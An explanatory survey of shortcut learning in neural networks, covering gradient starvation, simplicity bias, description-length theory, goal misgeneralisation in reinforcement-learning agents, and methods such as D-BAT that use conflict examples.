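At the start both probabilities are 0.5, so the changes are 1.35η and 0.5η. The change in the first step is still 2.7 times as large for the easy input. The table shows how the model changes from there with a learning rate of 0.1.

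| Step | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Easy input's share of the majority margin | Confidence in correct label, majority | Confidence in correct label, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 87% | 88.4% | 18% |
| 50 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 78% | 95.5% | 16% |
| 230 | 0.62 | 1.84 | 50% | 97.6% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 3.57 | 30% | 99.4% | 88% |
| 10,000 | 0.49 | 6.05 | 20% | 99.9% | 99% |

At about step 50, *w*₁ stops growing. The majority outnumbers the conflict examples by 19 to 1, so this happens when the error on each conflict example reaches 19 times the error on each majority example. After that, the conflict examples dominate the gradient for *w*₁, and *w*₁ shrinks. Both groups keep pushing *w*₂ up. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, measured a comparable imbalance in small transformers. When conflict examples made up 10% of the data, they ended up with roughly 9 to 17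 times as much gradient as the rest.

The weight on the easy input levels off at ln(19)/6, or about 0.49. Because *w*₂ keeps growing slowly without limit, the easy input's share of the margin tends to zero.

Early stopping would prevent this recovery. Accuracy stays at 95% from the first step until about step 230, when the model gets the conflict examples right, although the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.14 by step 50. An engineer who watched accuracy on ordinary held-out data would see no improvement for more than 200 steps and might well stop training, leaving a model that fails on every conflict example.

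If the hard input is noisy, the model keeps relying on the easy one however long it trains. Suppose *x*₂ has the wrong sign in 2% of examples, independently of *x*₁. The best possible model then weighs the two inputs by their reliability. The easy input contributes ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 to the score and the hard one contributes ln(0.98/0.02) = 3.89. The weight on *x*₁ settles at 0.98, twice its level without noise. The model still classifies a conflict example correctly when *x*₂ has the right sign, but with only 72% confidence. If *x*₂ is wrong in 10% of examples, its contribution drops to 2.20, and the model follows the easy input whenever the two disagree.

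In that last case, the shortcut is the more reliable signal in the training data, so the model isn't making a mistake about that data. The size of the easy input affects how fast the model reaches these final contributions but doesn't change them.

### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed the idea into a general theory of features that compete during training. They illustrate it with a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network can predict every move in the book by following the arrows, and once it does, it has no error left to learn chess from.

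Their theory uses an approximation for very wide networks called the neural tangent kernel. In such networks the weights barely move during training, so the output is nearly a linear function of the weights. The researchers could then split the network's behaviour into separate directions, which they call features. Each has a strength *s*, which depends on the data and the initial network, and a response *z*, which measures how much the trained network uses it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger lowers the final response to feature 2:

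d*z*₂/d(*s*₁²) < 0

They proved that this happens for two slightly coupled features of unequal strength when a network trains on two classes with cross-entropy and a small penalty on its weights. The theorem covers a narrow case, but their experiments suggest the effect is more general. In one experiment, a network with 500 hidden neurons had to separate two curved groups of points. When the groups overlapped horizontally, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers moved the groups just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, different network designs and several standard regularisation methods did not restore the curved boundary.

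Pezeshki and colleagues also tested the explanation by training networks with spectral decoupling, which replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, so the network gains less from becoming more confident. They trained networks to tell blond hair from dark on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Only 0.85% of the training images showed blond men. Standard training gave 94.6% accuracy on average but 40.4% on the worst group, the blond men. Spectral decoupling raised the worst-group accuracy to 83.2% and lowered the average to 91.6%. Because the data was the same, the networks could have learned more about hair from it than they did under standard training.

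The two-input model shows why such a penalty might help. Penalizing the squared output gives every example the same ideal margin. Both groups can reach that margin only if *w*₁ is zero, so the trained model doesn't use the easy input at all. Without conflict examples, though, the penalty leaves the 3:1 ratio unchanged.

Another of their experiments used handwritten digits whose colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples. Standard training scored 23.7% on the test and spectral decoupling scored 68.4%. This is weaker evidence of starvation because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape could predict at most 75% of the training labels, fewer than the colour could. The researchers also used the test data to choose their settings, as was done for the methods they compared with.

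### Why a perfect fit can still depend on the shortcut

The two-input model can fit conflict examples only by using the hard input. A real network can also memorise them, using details unique to each photograph. Cross-entropy affects which of these it does.

When a linear model can fit every training example, gradient descent on cross-entropy moves towards the maximum-margin classifier, which has the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give every example at least a fixed margin. Suppose there are 100 training examples, including five conflict examples, and each of the 100 has one private input of size 10 that is zero for all the others. For a margin of 1, the solution has *w*₁ and *w*₂ both close to 0.21. The contributions to the margin are then as follows.

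| Example | Easy input | Hard input | Private input | Margin in training | Margin on a new example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | +0.64 | +0.21 | +0.15 | 1 | +0.85 |
| Conflict | −0.64 | +0.21 | +1.42 | 1 | −0.42 |

The model fits every training example equally well, but it fails on new conflict examples because it has learned nothing about their private inputs. Using the easy input helps with 95 examples at once, and memorising the other five takes only small weights because their private inputs are large. If the private inputs have size 1 instead of 10, memorising takes much larger weights. The solution then has *w*₁ near 0.015 and *w*₂ near 0.95, and it classifies new conflict examples correctly.

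This kind of memorisation would explain Sagawa and colleagues' result on Waterbirds. Puli and colleagues (2023) attributed shortcut learning to cross-entropy's preference for maximum-margin solutions, and proposed controlling the margin rather than maximising it.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that this preference is not the only major cause. They analysed linear networks trained with squared error, which penalises any margin other than the target and so gives no reward for a larger one. Their data consists of clusters, with large clusters for examples that fit the shortcut and small ones for conflict examples. If the cluster centres are at right angles, the weight on the direction of one cluster is, apart from its sign,

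*w* = π‖μ‖ / (*v* + π‖μ‖²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, ‖μ‖ is the distance of its centre from zero, and *v* is the average variance within clusters. If *v* is zero, π cancels out and the size of the cluster makes no difference. Take centres at distance 1 and a variance of 0.25. A cluster with 47.5% of the data then gets a weight of 0.66, and one with 2.5% gets 0.09. Lim and colleagues therefore trace the shortcut's lasting influence to the spread of examples within each group, much as noise in *x*₂ made the easy input's influence permanent above.

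Changing the loss doesn't help when the training data has no conflict examples. Squared error would also train the two-input model's weights in a 3:1 ratio, because every example still pushes them in the same direction.

### Simplicity bias

In the two-input model, the easy signal is the larger one. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) instead define a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left, and four if the two classes alternate in five bands along a line.

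Their best-known experiment joins pictures from two standard collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each image has a handwritten digit in one half and a photograph of a vehicle in the other. Images in one class always pair a zero with a car, and images in the other always pair a one with a truck, so either half is enough to determine the label.

To find out which half a trained network used, the researchers replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. Swapping the digits reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while swapping the vehicles had essentially no effect, even on its confidence. The result held for four well-known network designs. One of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when classifying the vehicles alone, so it could learn the harder half.

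*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) extended the test to images with four parts: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle or other CIFAR-10 object. The researchers trained 32 small networks at a time with various standard regularisation methods, and repeated each experiment five times. Every network used only the handwritten digit and did no better than chance on the other parts.

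These collages contain no conflict examples, so the network can ignore the photograph without losing training accuracy. The digits were also slightly more predictive, since GoogLeNet could not classify the vehicles perfectly. Another of Shah and colleagues' experiments avoids both problems. Its simple input predicted the label 95% of the time, while each of its 49 complex inputs, with seven alternating bands, predicted it perfectly. Small networks trained on the complex inputs alone reached 100% test accuracy. Those trained with the simple input as well reached only about 95%, and randomising that input reduced their accuracy to chance.

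The same networks scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on their training data, which is more than the simple input alone allows. They must have fitted many of the ambiguous training examples another way, most likely by memorising them, since they did not learn the complex features well enough to use them on new examples. Shah and colleagues tried many combinations of training settings and none fixed this, though they note that others might.

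### Predictivity and availability

The experiments so far vary how easy a signal is (its availability), but often also change how reliable it is (its predictivity). In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) set out to control the two separately. They created artificial data with two hidden quantities, a shortcut and an intended feature. Each equaled the label plus noise, after scaling, and the amount of noise determined its predictivity. The intended feature always had the right sign in 90% of examples, and the shortcut in 90% or fewer.

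They varied availability in two ways. Amplification multiplied a feature by a constant, like the factor of 3 in the two-input model, before adding it to the network's 100 inputs. Nesting first passed a feature through layers of a random network, so the classifier had to undo a more complicated transformation to recover it.

Some use of the shortcut is optimal on this data because both features are noisy. The researchers therefore calculated how much the best possible classifier would rely on the shortcut and subtracted that from the trained network's reliance. The difference, which they call shortcut bias, lies between −1 and 1. Networks preferred the more available feature when both were equally predictive and, with enough amplification, even when it was less predictive. In one example, the bias was 0.53. Deeper networks had a larger bias.

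Linear networks had almost no bias toward the more available feature, but adding a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons was enough to create one. Hermann and colleagues also proved a version of this result for very wide two-layer networks. When two features are equally predictive, a ReLU network is more sensitive to the more available one, while a linear network is equally sensitive to both. The proof assumes that noise is very low and replaces the exact formula for ReLU networks with an approximation. The difference appears only in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure, so the theorem shows the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size.

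When the hard input is noisy, the two-input linear model prefers the large input only temporarily, because training eventually gives both inputs the correct weight, whatever their size. Hermann and colleagues found that in a nonlinear network the preference can remain after training, which the two-input model does not explain.

They found the same bias in photographs. On a version of Waterbirds where the bird type was 99% predictive, they gradually made the background more predictive. Accuracy on conflict images fell much further than it would have for the best possible classifier. Making the birds larger, or removing patches or colour from the background, improved accuracy on those images. Networks may therefore rely on the background partly because it covers so much of the picture.

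### A proof that the shortcut comes first

Most of the theory above treats networks as linear or nearly linear. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses an ordinary network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Both layers are trained together using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step.

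Every input in the data is +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two inputs differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). The third input is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a small share of conflict examples. The remaining inputs are random.

The shortcut here is easier to learn from than the other two inputs, although it is no larger. With 5% conflict examples, the average of the third input times the label is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. For each of the first two inputs, this average is zero, because both labels are equally common whichever value the input takes. Those two inputs predict the label only through their product. A network with small random weights therefore starts with a strong gradient towards the shortcut and only a very weak one towards XOR.

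The proof follows training through two main phases. In the first phase, the shortcut's weights grow exponentially and come to control nearly all predictions. The XOR feature grows at a similar relative rate but starts much smaller. In the second phase, the network is already confident on the majority examples, so their gradients shrink and the XOR feature can barely grow. By the time a network trained without the shortcut would have learned XOR, this network's accuracy is close to 100% on the majority examples and close to 0% on conflict examples.

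The result holds with high probability as the number of inputs, *d*, grows. It requires small initial weights, large batches of fresh examples at every step, and a sufficiently wide network. The most restrictive assumption is that the share of conflict examples shrinks faster than 1/log *d*, and so approaches zero. Only the second phase depends on this assumption, so the shortcut's early lead also holds when conflict examples make up a fixed share of the data.

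For a fixed share *c* of conflict examples, LaBonte and Muthukumar use simulations and a simplified calculation for a single neuron. The shortcut's contribution rises to ln((1 − *c*)/*c*), which is 2.94 when *c* is 5%. The easy input in the two-input model would settle at the same value if *w*₂ stayed at zero. XOR then grows at a rate of 2*c*(1 − *c*) ln((1 − *c*)/*c*), which is 0.28 when *c* is 5% and 0.09 when it is 1%. At 1%, XOR takes roughly three times as long to overtake the shortcut.

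In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with enough conflict examples, the network eventually learned XOR. Some neurons specialised in XOR and others in the shortcut, and the shortcut never disappeared. Good accuracy on conflict examples therefore would not show that the shortcut is gone from the network's neurons. LaBonte and Muthukumar could read both groups of neurons directly from the weights in such a simple network, but they did not test whether people could recognise either group.

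### What does "easy" mean?

In these studies, networks prefer easy signals, but the measure of ease varies. In the two-input model, ease is the size of the signal. Pezeshki and colleagues' "strength" is similar, although Hermann and colleagues object that it mixes availability with predictivity. Shah and colleagues use the simplicity of the boundary, a measure that also explains the XOR result. Marty and colleagues use description length.

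Lim and colleagues derive learning speed from the neural tangent kernel. The error along each of the kernel's directions shrinks as e^(−ηλ*t*), where η is the learning rate, λ is the direction's eigenvalue and *t* is training time. If one direction has ten times the eigenvalue of another, its error shrinks by the same factor in a tenth of the time. In image networks, they found that the directions with the largest eigenvalues corresponded mainly to the background in Waterbirds and to a small patch added to MNIST digits.

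The measures can disagree, because a large signal may need a complicated boundary and a simple rule may depend on a faint signal. Studies also define bias differently, which explains why Lim and colleagues found that shortcuts strongly influence linear networks while Hermann and colleagues found almost no bias in them. Lim and colleagues calculated the shortcut's influence in the best linear solution for the training data. Hermann and colleagues counted as bias only what remained after subtracting that kind of influence.

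The claim that networks learn easy features first can also be circular, because it is true by definition if "easy" just means "what the network learns first". Hermann and colleagues' general definition of availability comes close to this, because it refers to whatever makes a model use a feature more than its predictivity would justify. Their artificial experiments avoid the problem by fixing amplification and nesting before training. In Waterbirds, they first inferred that the background was more available because networks relied on it too much, but that inference alone doesn't explain the reliance. They then got real evidence by changing the background's size and colour and finding that reliance changed as well.

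Shah and colleagues' definition is not circular for their artificial data, because anyone can count the pieces of the boundary in advance. It is harder to apply to real images, such as the photographs of cars and trucks, which they treated as complex by analogy without counting the pieces needed to separate the two classes. Eigenvalues can be computed before training, but they depend on the network's design as well as the data, so a feature that is easy for one network may be hard for another. No current measure reliably ranks all the features in an ordinary photograph by difficulty.

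### When the same bias helps

A preference for easy signals often makes networks more accurate on new data. Suppose *x*₂ in the two-input model is a speck of dust instead of the bird, and the speck happens to match the label in every training image. Giving it only a tenth of the influence then helps, because the coincidence will not continue in new images. The training data and gradients are the same as before, so gradient descent suppresses *x*₂ equally whether it is the intended feature or an accident.

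Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that gradient starvation protects networks from overfitting when the strongest features are the same in training and testing. Teney and colleagues note that researchers have proposed simplicity bias as a reason neural networks succeed. Removing the bias could therefore make a network rely on more coincidences. Conflict examples are more selective because they discourage a particular shortcut without removing the general preference for simple rules.

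## How much data, and of what kind, stops a network from relying on a shortcut?

More training data does little to weaken a shortcut unless some of the new examples contradict it. Marty and colleagues' theory predicts how many examples a network needs before it switches from a shortcut to the intended feature. The number depends on how often the shortcut fails, and if it never fails in training, no number is enough. For example, game-playing agents trained on 100,000 different CoinRun levels still ran past the coin when it was somewhere new, because it had been in the same place in every training level.

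### Paying for a rule and for its mistakes

Marty and colleagues treat learning as a compression problem. Suppose one person wants to send the labels of a set of images to someone who already has the images. The sender can describe a rule for predicting the labels and then add whatever information is needed to correct it. The length of the whole message, in bits, is

*L* + *N* × (average cost per label)

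where *L* is the length of the rule's description and *N* is the number of examples. A label to which the rule gives probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits, which is the usual loss in different units, so a coin flip costs one bit. According to the minimum description length principle, the best rule is the one with the shortest total message.

No rule can predict random noise, so part of the number of bits needed to encode each label is the same for every rule. The rest is the excess, the extra bits per example from using the rule's probabilities instead of the true ones. Describing the rule takes a fixed number of bits, but the total excess grows with *N*. As the dataset grows, the rule with the shortest total encoding therefore changes from a simple one to a more accurate one.

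In an invented example, a shortcut takes 200 bits to describe and needs 0.1 extra bits per example to encode the data. The intended rule takes 2,200 bits to describe and needs no extra bits. For *N* examples, the two totals are equal when 200 + 0.1*N* = 2,200, which gives *N* = 20,000. If the shortcut fails more often and needs 0.4 extra bits per example, the totals are equal at 5,000 examples.

| Training examples | Shortcut at 0.1 bit each | Shortcut at 0.4 bit each | Intended rule |
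|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 600 | 2,200 |
| 5,000 | 700 | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| 20,000 | 2,200 | 8,200 | 2,200 |
| 100,000 | 10,200 | 40,200 | 2,200 |

If the shortcut is wrong in a share *c* of the examples (the conflict examples) and the intended rule is always right, the shortcut needs −*c* log₂ *c* − (1 − *c*) log₂(1 − *c*) extra bits per example. That is 0.1 bit when *c* is about 1.3%, and 0.4 bit when *c* is about 8%. The intended rule therefore catches up at fairly similar numbers of conflict examples, about 260 in the dataset of 20,000 and about 400 in the dataset of 5,000, even though the first dataset is four times as large.

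The same formula separates the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its coverage. If the dataset of 20,000, with its 260 conflict examples, is doubled with the same mix, the shortcut's mistakes take 2,000 more bits to encode. If the new half contains no conflict examples, they take only about 260 more bits, one for each existing conflict example. The extra agreeing examples make the shortcut look more reliable, so each exception gets half its previous probability and takes one more bit to encode. When there are no exceptions, there are no mistakes to encode, and the shortcut's description stays 2,000 bits shorter however large the dataset becomes.

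### A test with coloured digits

To test the theory, Marty and colleagues built a version of Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits. A small network with two hidden layers had to classify each digit as below 5 or at least 5. The digit's shape was the intended feature and its colour was the shortcut.

The description length of a rule is hard to measure directly, so they estimated it from how quickly a network learns the rule. They shuffled every feature except one, trained networks on larger and larger samples of this data, and recorded the loss on new examples at each size. They then subtracted the final loss from each recorded loss and added up the differences to estimate the description length. A rule that a network learns from a few dozen examples has a small sum and counts as simple.

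This measure avoids some of the circularity in saying that networks learn easy features first, because the researchers took it on separate data, before checking which feature a network used when both were available. It still relies on the same kind of network, so it cannot explain why shapes take more examples to learn than colours.

In one experiment, colour matched the label in 75% of examples and shape matched it in all of them. Networks relied on colour when the dataset was small and on shape when it was large. To find the dataset size at which they switched, the researchers shuffled the colours and the shapes separately across the test images and compared how much each change reduced accuracy. Across all their experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 and were close in value. Networks also switched at a smaller dataset size when colour was less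 reliable, as in the invented example.

The networks switched gradually, although the theory predicts a sudden change. The theory only compares rules that use different features, and a real network can use some of both. The match between theory and experiment was close, but so far it has been shown only on tiny images and very simple networks, because the method requires training a new network from scratch for every dataset size.

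### When more data brings back an unreliable cue

The theory also implies an upper limit on how much data helps. Suppose the intended feature leaves some mistakes that a complicated but unreliable cue could remove. With enough data, removing those mistakes saves more description length than the cue adds, so the theory predicts that the network will use the cue.

Marty and colleagues tested this by dividing the images into two equal groups. In one group, digits labelled "small" were green and those labelled "large" were red. In the other group the colours were reversed, so colour alone did not predict the label. A column of pixels at the right edge of each image showed one of 100 random patterns, 50 for each group. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could tell which group an image belonged to and combine that with the colour to work out the label exactly. The researchers also flipped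 15% of the labels at random and coloured the digits to match the flipped labels, so shape could predict at most 85% of the labels.

A rule based on shape then needs about 0.61 bit more per example than one based on the patterns. If memorising the patterns took 20,000 bits more than learning the shapes, the pattern rule would give the shorter total description after about 33,000 examples. In the experiment, reliance on shape rose with the size of the dataset, peaked at intermediate sizes, and then fell as the networks switched to the patterns. According to the theory, a larger collection of patterns delays the switch because it takes more bits to describe.

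Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the amount of data can sometimes keep a network from relying on unreliable cues. This depends on the intended feature being imperfect. If the shape had predicted every label, switching to the patterns would not have improved the network's predictions. Imperfect features are common in practice. In the pneumonia example, knowing how common the disease is at a hospital improves predictions there, so a network trained on a large enough dataset may learn to recognise the hospital.

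They also suggest why pretraining (training on other data first) could help. A network that already represents shapes has less to learn, so the intended rule needs fewer bits. In the invented example, if pretraining cut the rule from 2,200 bits to 700, the network would switch to it at 5,000 examples instead of 20,000. They did not test this.

### Many levels with the coin in one place

In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward on every training level. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then moved the coins to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but uses them for the wrong goal.

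In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and found that their agent collected 59.13% of the coins on 50,000 test levels. A simple program that only moved or jumped to the right collected 55.50%, since coins often lie in its path. The difference of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be chance with so many levels, but Armstrong and colleagues think it probably comes from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

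Using even more levels didn't prevent the failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and nearly 100 million levels to draw from. (This is not the Shah who worked on the digit-and-vehicle collages.) Their agent also ran to the end. It earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible, so it was collecting coins by accident.

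The varied layouts forced the agents to learn to run, jump and dodge in general, but none tested what the agents were running towards. The levels that gave Hilton and colleagues their most readable features did not test this either.

Moving the coin had a much larger effect than adding levels. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and a higher share reduced it further. Even in many of those levels, going right would still have reached the coin, judging by how many coins Armstrong and colleagues' simple program picked up.

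Shah and colleagues instead varied the coin's position on every level, placing it 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along. The agent then collected coins anywhere in a level, including parts where it had never seen one.

| Study | Levels available | Coin in training | Test with the coin elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | 100,000 | always at the right end | usually runs past it |
| Langosco and colleagues | 100,000 | random in 2% of levels | runs past it much less often |
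| Armstrong and colleagues | 100,000 | always at the right end | collects 59.13%, against 55.50% for only moving right |
| Shah and colleagues | about 100 million | always at the right end | earns about as much as with an invisible coin |
| Shah and colleagues | about 100 million | anywhere in the last 20% | collects coins throughout the level |

A little variation is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese placed somewhere in a region at the top right of a maze. When the region was small, the agents kept heading for the corner even after the researchers moved the cheese elsewhere, and they still used location as a guide until the training region was quite large. The layout of the games may explain why the maze needed more variation than the coin game. An agent that runs right and looks out for nearby coins will pass most of them. An agent that goes to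 the corner of a maze before looking for cheese will miss any cheese in another branch, but training with the cheese near the corner doesn't penalise that habit.

Coverage can also depend on how long an episode lasts. Shah and colleagues trained agents in a grid world where apples gave a reward, monsters took reward away by colliding with the agent, and shields destroyed monsters. Monsters were almost always present in the first 25 steps, so shields were useful then. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields in 200-step tests after the monsters were gone, and picked up fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which had experienced a world without monsters, did not keep collecting shields. That situation is rare in 25-step episodes, however many of them an agent trains on.

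### Underspecification

When several rules fit the training data equally well but give different answers elsewhere, the data does not specify which one the network should learn. Langosco and colleagues call this problem underspecification, a term they take from a 2020 paper by D'Amour and colleagues. Unless someone supplies extra information, which rule the network learns depends on its design, the training algorithm and chance.

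The problem also occurs outside neural networks. Shah and colleagues describe an assistant that learns to book flights by watching a customer, Alice. It scores each flight with a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. Alice's true weights are −1 for cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for a night flight. In the two past choices available, she took a non-stop flight at night and turned down flights with a stop.

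Weights of 1, −5 and 2 explain both choices just as well, because the −5 for a stop decides them. But an assistant with those weights would look for expensive night flights. A thousand more choices between non-stop flights and flights with a stop could still fail to distinguish these weights from Alice's. A single choice between two daytime non-stop flights at different prices would reveal the sign of the first weight, because the cheaper flight scores higher with Alice's weights and the more expensive one scores higher with the assistant's.

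Langosco and colleagues tested which feature a network relies on when two features fit its training data equally well. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training data had not favoured colour over shape, so the preference came from the network and the way it learned.

Two parts of the same agent can learn different rules from the same levels. To compare the CoinRun agent's policy with its value function, the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The value function was highest just before the wall, where the coin normally was, but the agent walked through the wall and kept going right in all 114 cases where it got that far. The value function had learned something like "reach the wall", while the policy had learned something like "move right".

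Shah and colleagues recommend more diverse training data, the obvious remedy, but point out that designers have to anticipate which kinds of diversity will matter. Many things stay fixed throughout training without anybody noticing. In one simulated world, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a partner who knew the order. When the researchers substituted a partner who always went the wrong way, the agent followed it and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe them. Its training had never included an unreliable partner. The team that built the agent proposed adding a wider range of partners, but they had to know about the problem before they could propose this.

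### When balanced data does worse

Chou and Hoang found a case where making conflict examples half of the dataset was the worst choice for teaching a network the intended rule. They trained small transformers, the kind of network used in language models, on sequences of five numbers from 0 to 19. The label was whether the sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. They varied the share of the 16,384 training examples in which the two agreed.

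A network passed the test if it classified all 2,048 new conflict examples correctly in at least one check during training. The table gives the share of 30 runs that passed. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that select which inputs to combine.

| Network | 50% agree | 70% agree | 90% agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
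| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

As expected, one-layer networks were more likely to stay stuck on the shortcut the more often it gave the right answer. Two-layer networks became less likely to stay stuck, which Chou and Hoang attribute to shortcut saturation. When the shortcut works 90% of the time, the network soon predicts the agreeing examples almost perfectly. As in the two-input model, the conflict examples then dominate the gradient and push the network towards the sum. They suggest that a second layer gives the network room to develop the new rule while keeping the old one. At 50%, the shortcut is no better than chance, so the network never learns it and saturation doesn't occur.

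The measurements fit this account but do not establish it. In two-layer, two-head networks with 90% agreement, attention at its peak ranked the numbers almost exactly by size, as finding the largest number requires, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation fell to 0.68 by the end of training, and with balanced data it never rose above about 0.30. Chou and Hoang did not test whether the networks would still learn the sum if saturation were blocked.

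Another possible explanation is that the shortcut leads the network to represent whether individual numbers are odd or even, which it also needs for the sum. Whether a sum is odd or even is hard to learn for the same reason as XOR, because a single number gives almost no information about it. In the two-layer, two-head networks, the score for information about individual numbers had already reached 0.80, close to its maximum of 0.87, when the shortcut was at its strongest. If so, the networks trained on balanced data failed because they hadn't learned the rule, not because they relied on a shortcut.

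The result fits poorly with the description-length theory, which predicts that a network will drop a shortcut sooner if the shortcut fails more often. Marty and colleagues measure a rule's description length on data where every other feature is shuffled. For this task, that data would be close to the balanced data, on which the two-layer, two-head network never passed. The theory would then give the rule a very long description length and predict no switch at 90% either. It assumes that a network can learn each feature separately, but here learning one feature may help the network learn another.

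It is unclear how far the finding extends. When Chou and Hoang used numbers from 0 to 10, the two-layer, two-head networks passed in all ten runs even with balanced data. On a harder version with three possible labels, a one-layer network did best. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head networks passed at 90% agreement, but 15 of them later lost the ability. The 90% dataset still contained about 1,600 conflict examples, so these results don't suggest that a network can pass without them.

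### Conflict examples without labels

Collecting conflict examples is often easier than labelling them. A wildlife camera may take thousands of pictures of ducks in unusual places before anyone labels them. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method, D-BAT, that uses unlabelled examples like these to find different rules that fit the labelled data.

The method trains one model in the usual way, and it will probably learn the shortcut. It then trains a second model to fit the same labelled data while disagreeing with the first on the unlabelled data. For two classes, the loss of the second model includes this penalty on every unlabelled example:

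−log(*p*₁*q*₂ + *p*₂*q*₁)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the first model's probabilities for the two classes, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the second model's. The sum in brackets is the chance that the models would disagree if each picked a class at random according to its own probabilities.

Suppose the first model relies on the background, so it gives "landbird" a probability of 90% for an unlabelled image of a duck in a forest. If the second model does the same, the chance of disagreement is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71, using natural logarithms. If the second model instead gives "waterbird" 90%, the chance of disagreement rises to 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20. A model that used the background could not make that prediction and still fit the labelled images, so training pushes the second model towards another feature, such as the shape of the bird.

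This only works if the unlabelled pictures include conflict examples. If every unlabelled duck is on a lake, as in the labelled data, a second model that disagrees with the first about those ducks will tend to get the labelled ones wrong too. The method also cannot identify the intended feature, so the second model might replace the background with another shortcut, such as the brightness of the picture. Pagliardini and colleagues suggest using a few labelled examples from the new setting to choose between the models. Without such examples, averaging the two models' predictions at least makes the combined model uncertain where they disagree. Pagliardini and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, the method encourages models to use different features, and they report that it reduced shortcut learning on several datasets.

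Armstrong and colleagues applied a similar idea to CoinRun, using an algorithm called ACE. Their agent first trained on ordinary levels with rewards. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, recording 50 steps in each, without any information about reward. From these recordings, ACE produced reaching the right-hand end and reaching the coin as two possible explanations for what had earned the reward in training.

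An agent that pursued the average of the two guesses collected 65.42% of the coins, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. In another version, a person looked at one typical image for each guess and chose the guess whose image showed the coin. After further training on that guess, the agent collected 71.70%. The person's choice supplied one bit of information that 100,000 levels of ordinary training had not provided.

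ACE belongs to the researchers' company and the paper does not explain how it works, so outsiders cannot check how it produced those two guesses. Armstrong and colleagues also did not compare it with an agent trained on randomly placed coins with real rewards. This makes it hard to tell how many of the remaining 28% of coins the agent missed because it had the wrong goal, and how many because it ran into a monster first.

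## What does a shortcut look like inside a trained network?

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise birds. Poor accuracy on conflict examples does not show whether it has, because the network may lack a feature for the bird or may have one but give it too little weight. Researchers who looked inside image networks usually found the shortcut easy to recognise. They often found the intended feature as well, especially in networks first trained on many varied photographs.

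### Neurons that respond to the surroundings

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, with about 1,300 training images in each. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, asked paid online workers whether the neurons that matter most for a class respond to the object itself or to something around it.

The researchers studied the 2,048 neurons in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. The final layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of these neurons' activations. The researchers measured a neuron's importance for a class by multiplying its average activation on images the network assigned to that class by its weight in the class's score. For example, a neuron with an average activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 adds 0.6 to the score on average. They kept the five most important neurons for each of 232 classes,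 which gave 1,160 neuron-class pairs.

For each pair, the workers saw the five images that activated the neuron most, heatmaps of where it responded, and versions of the images altered to raise the activation further. The altered versions help when a heatmap covers two things. One heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered image showed that the neuron responded to the wires. The workers decided whether the neuron focused on the main object, a separate object or the background. Five workers judged each pair, and the majority answer counted.

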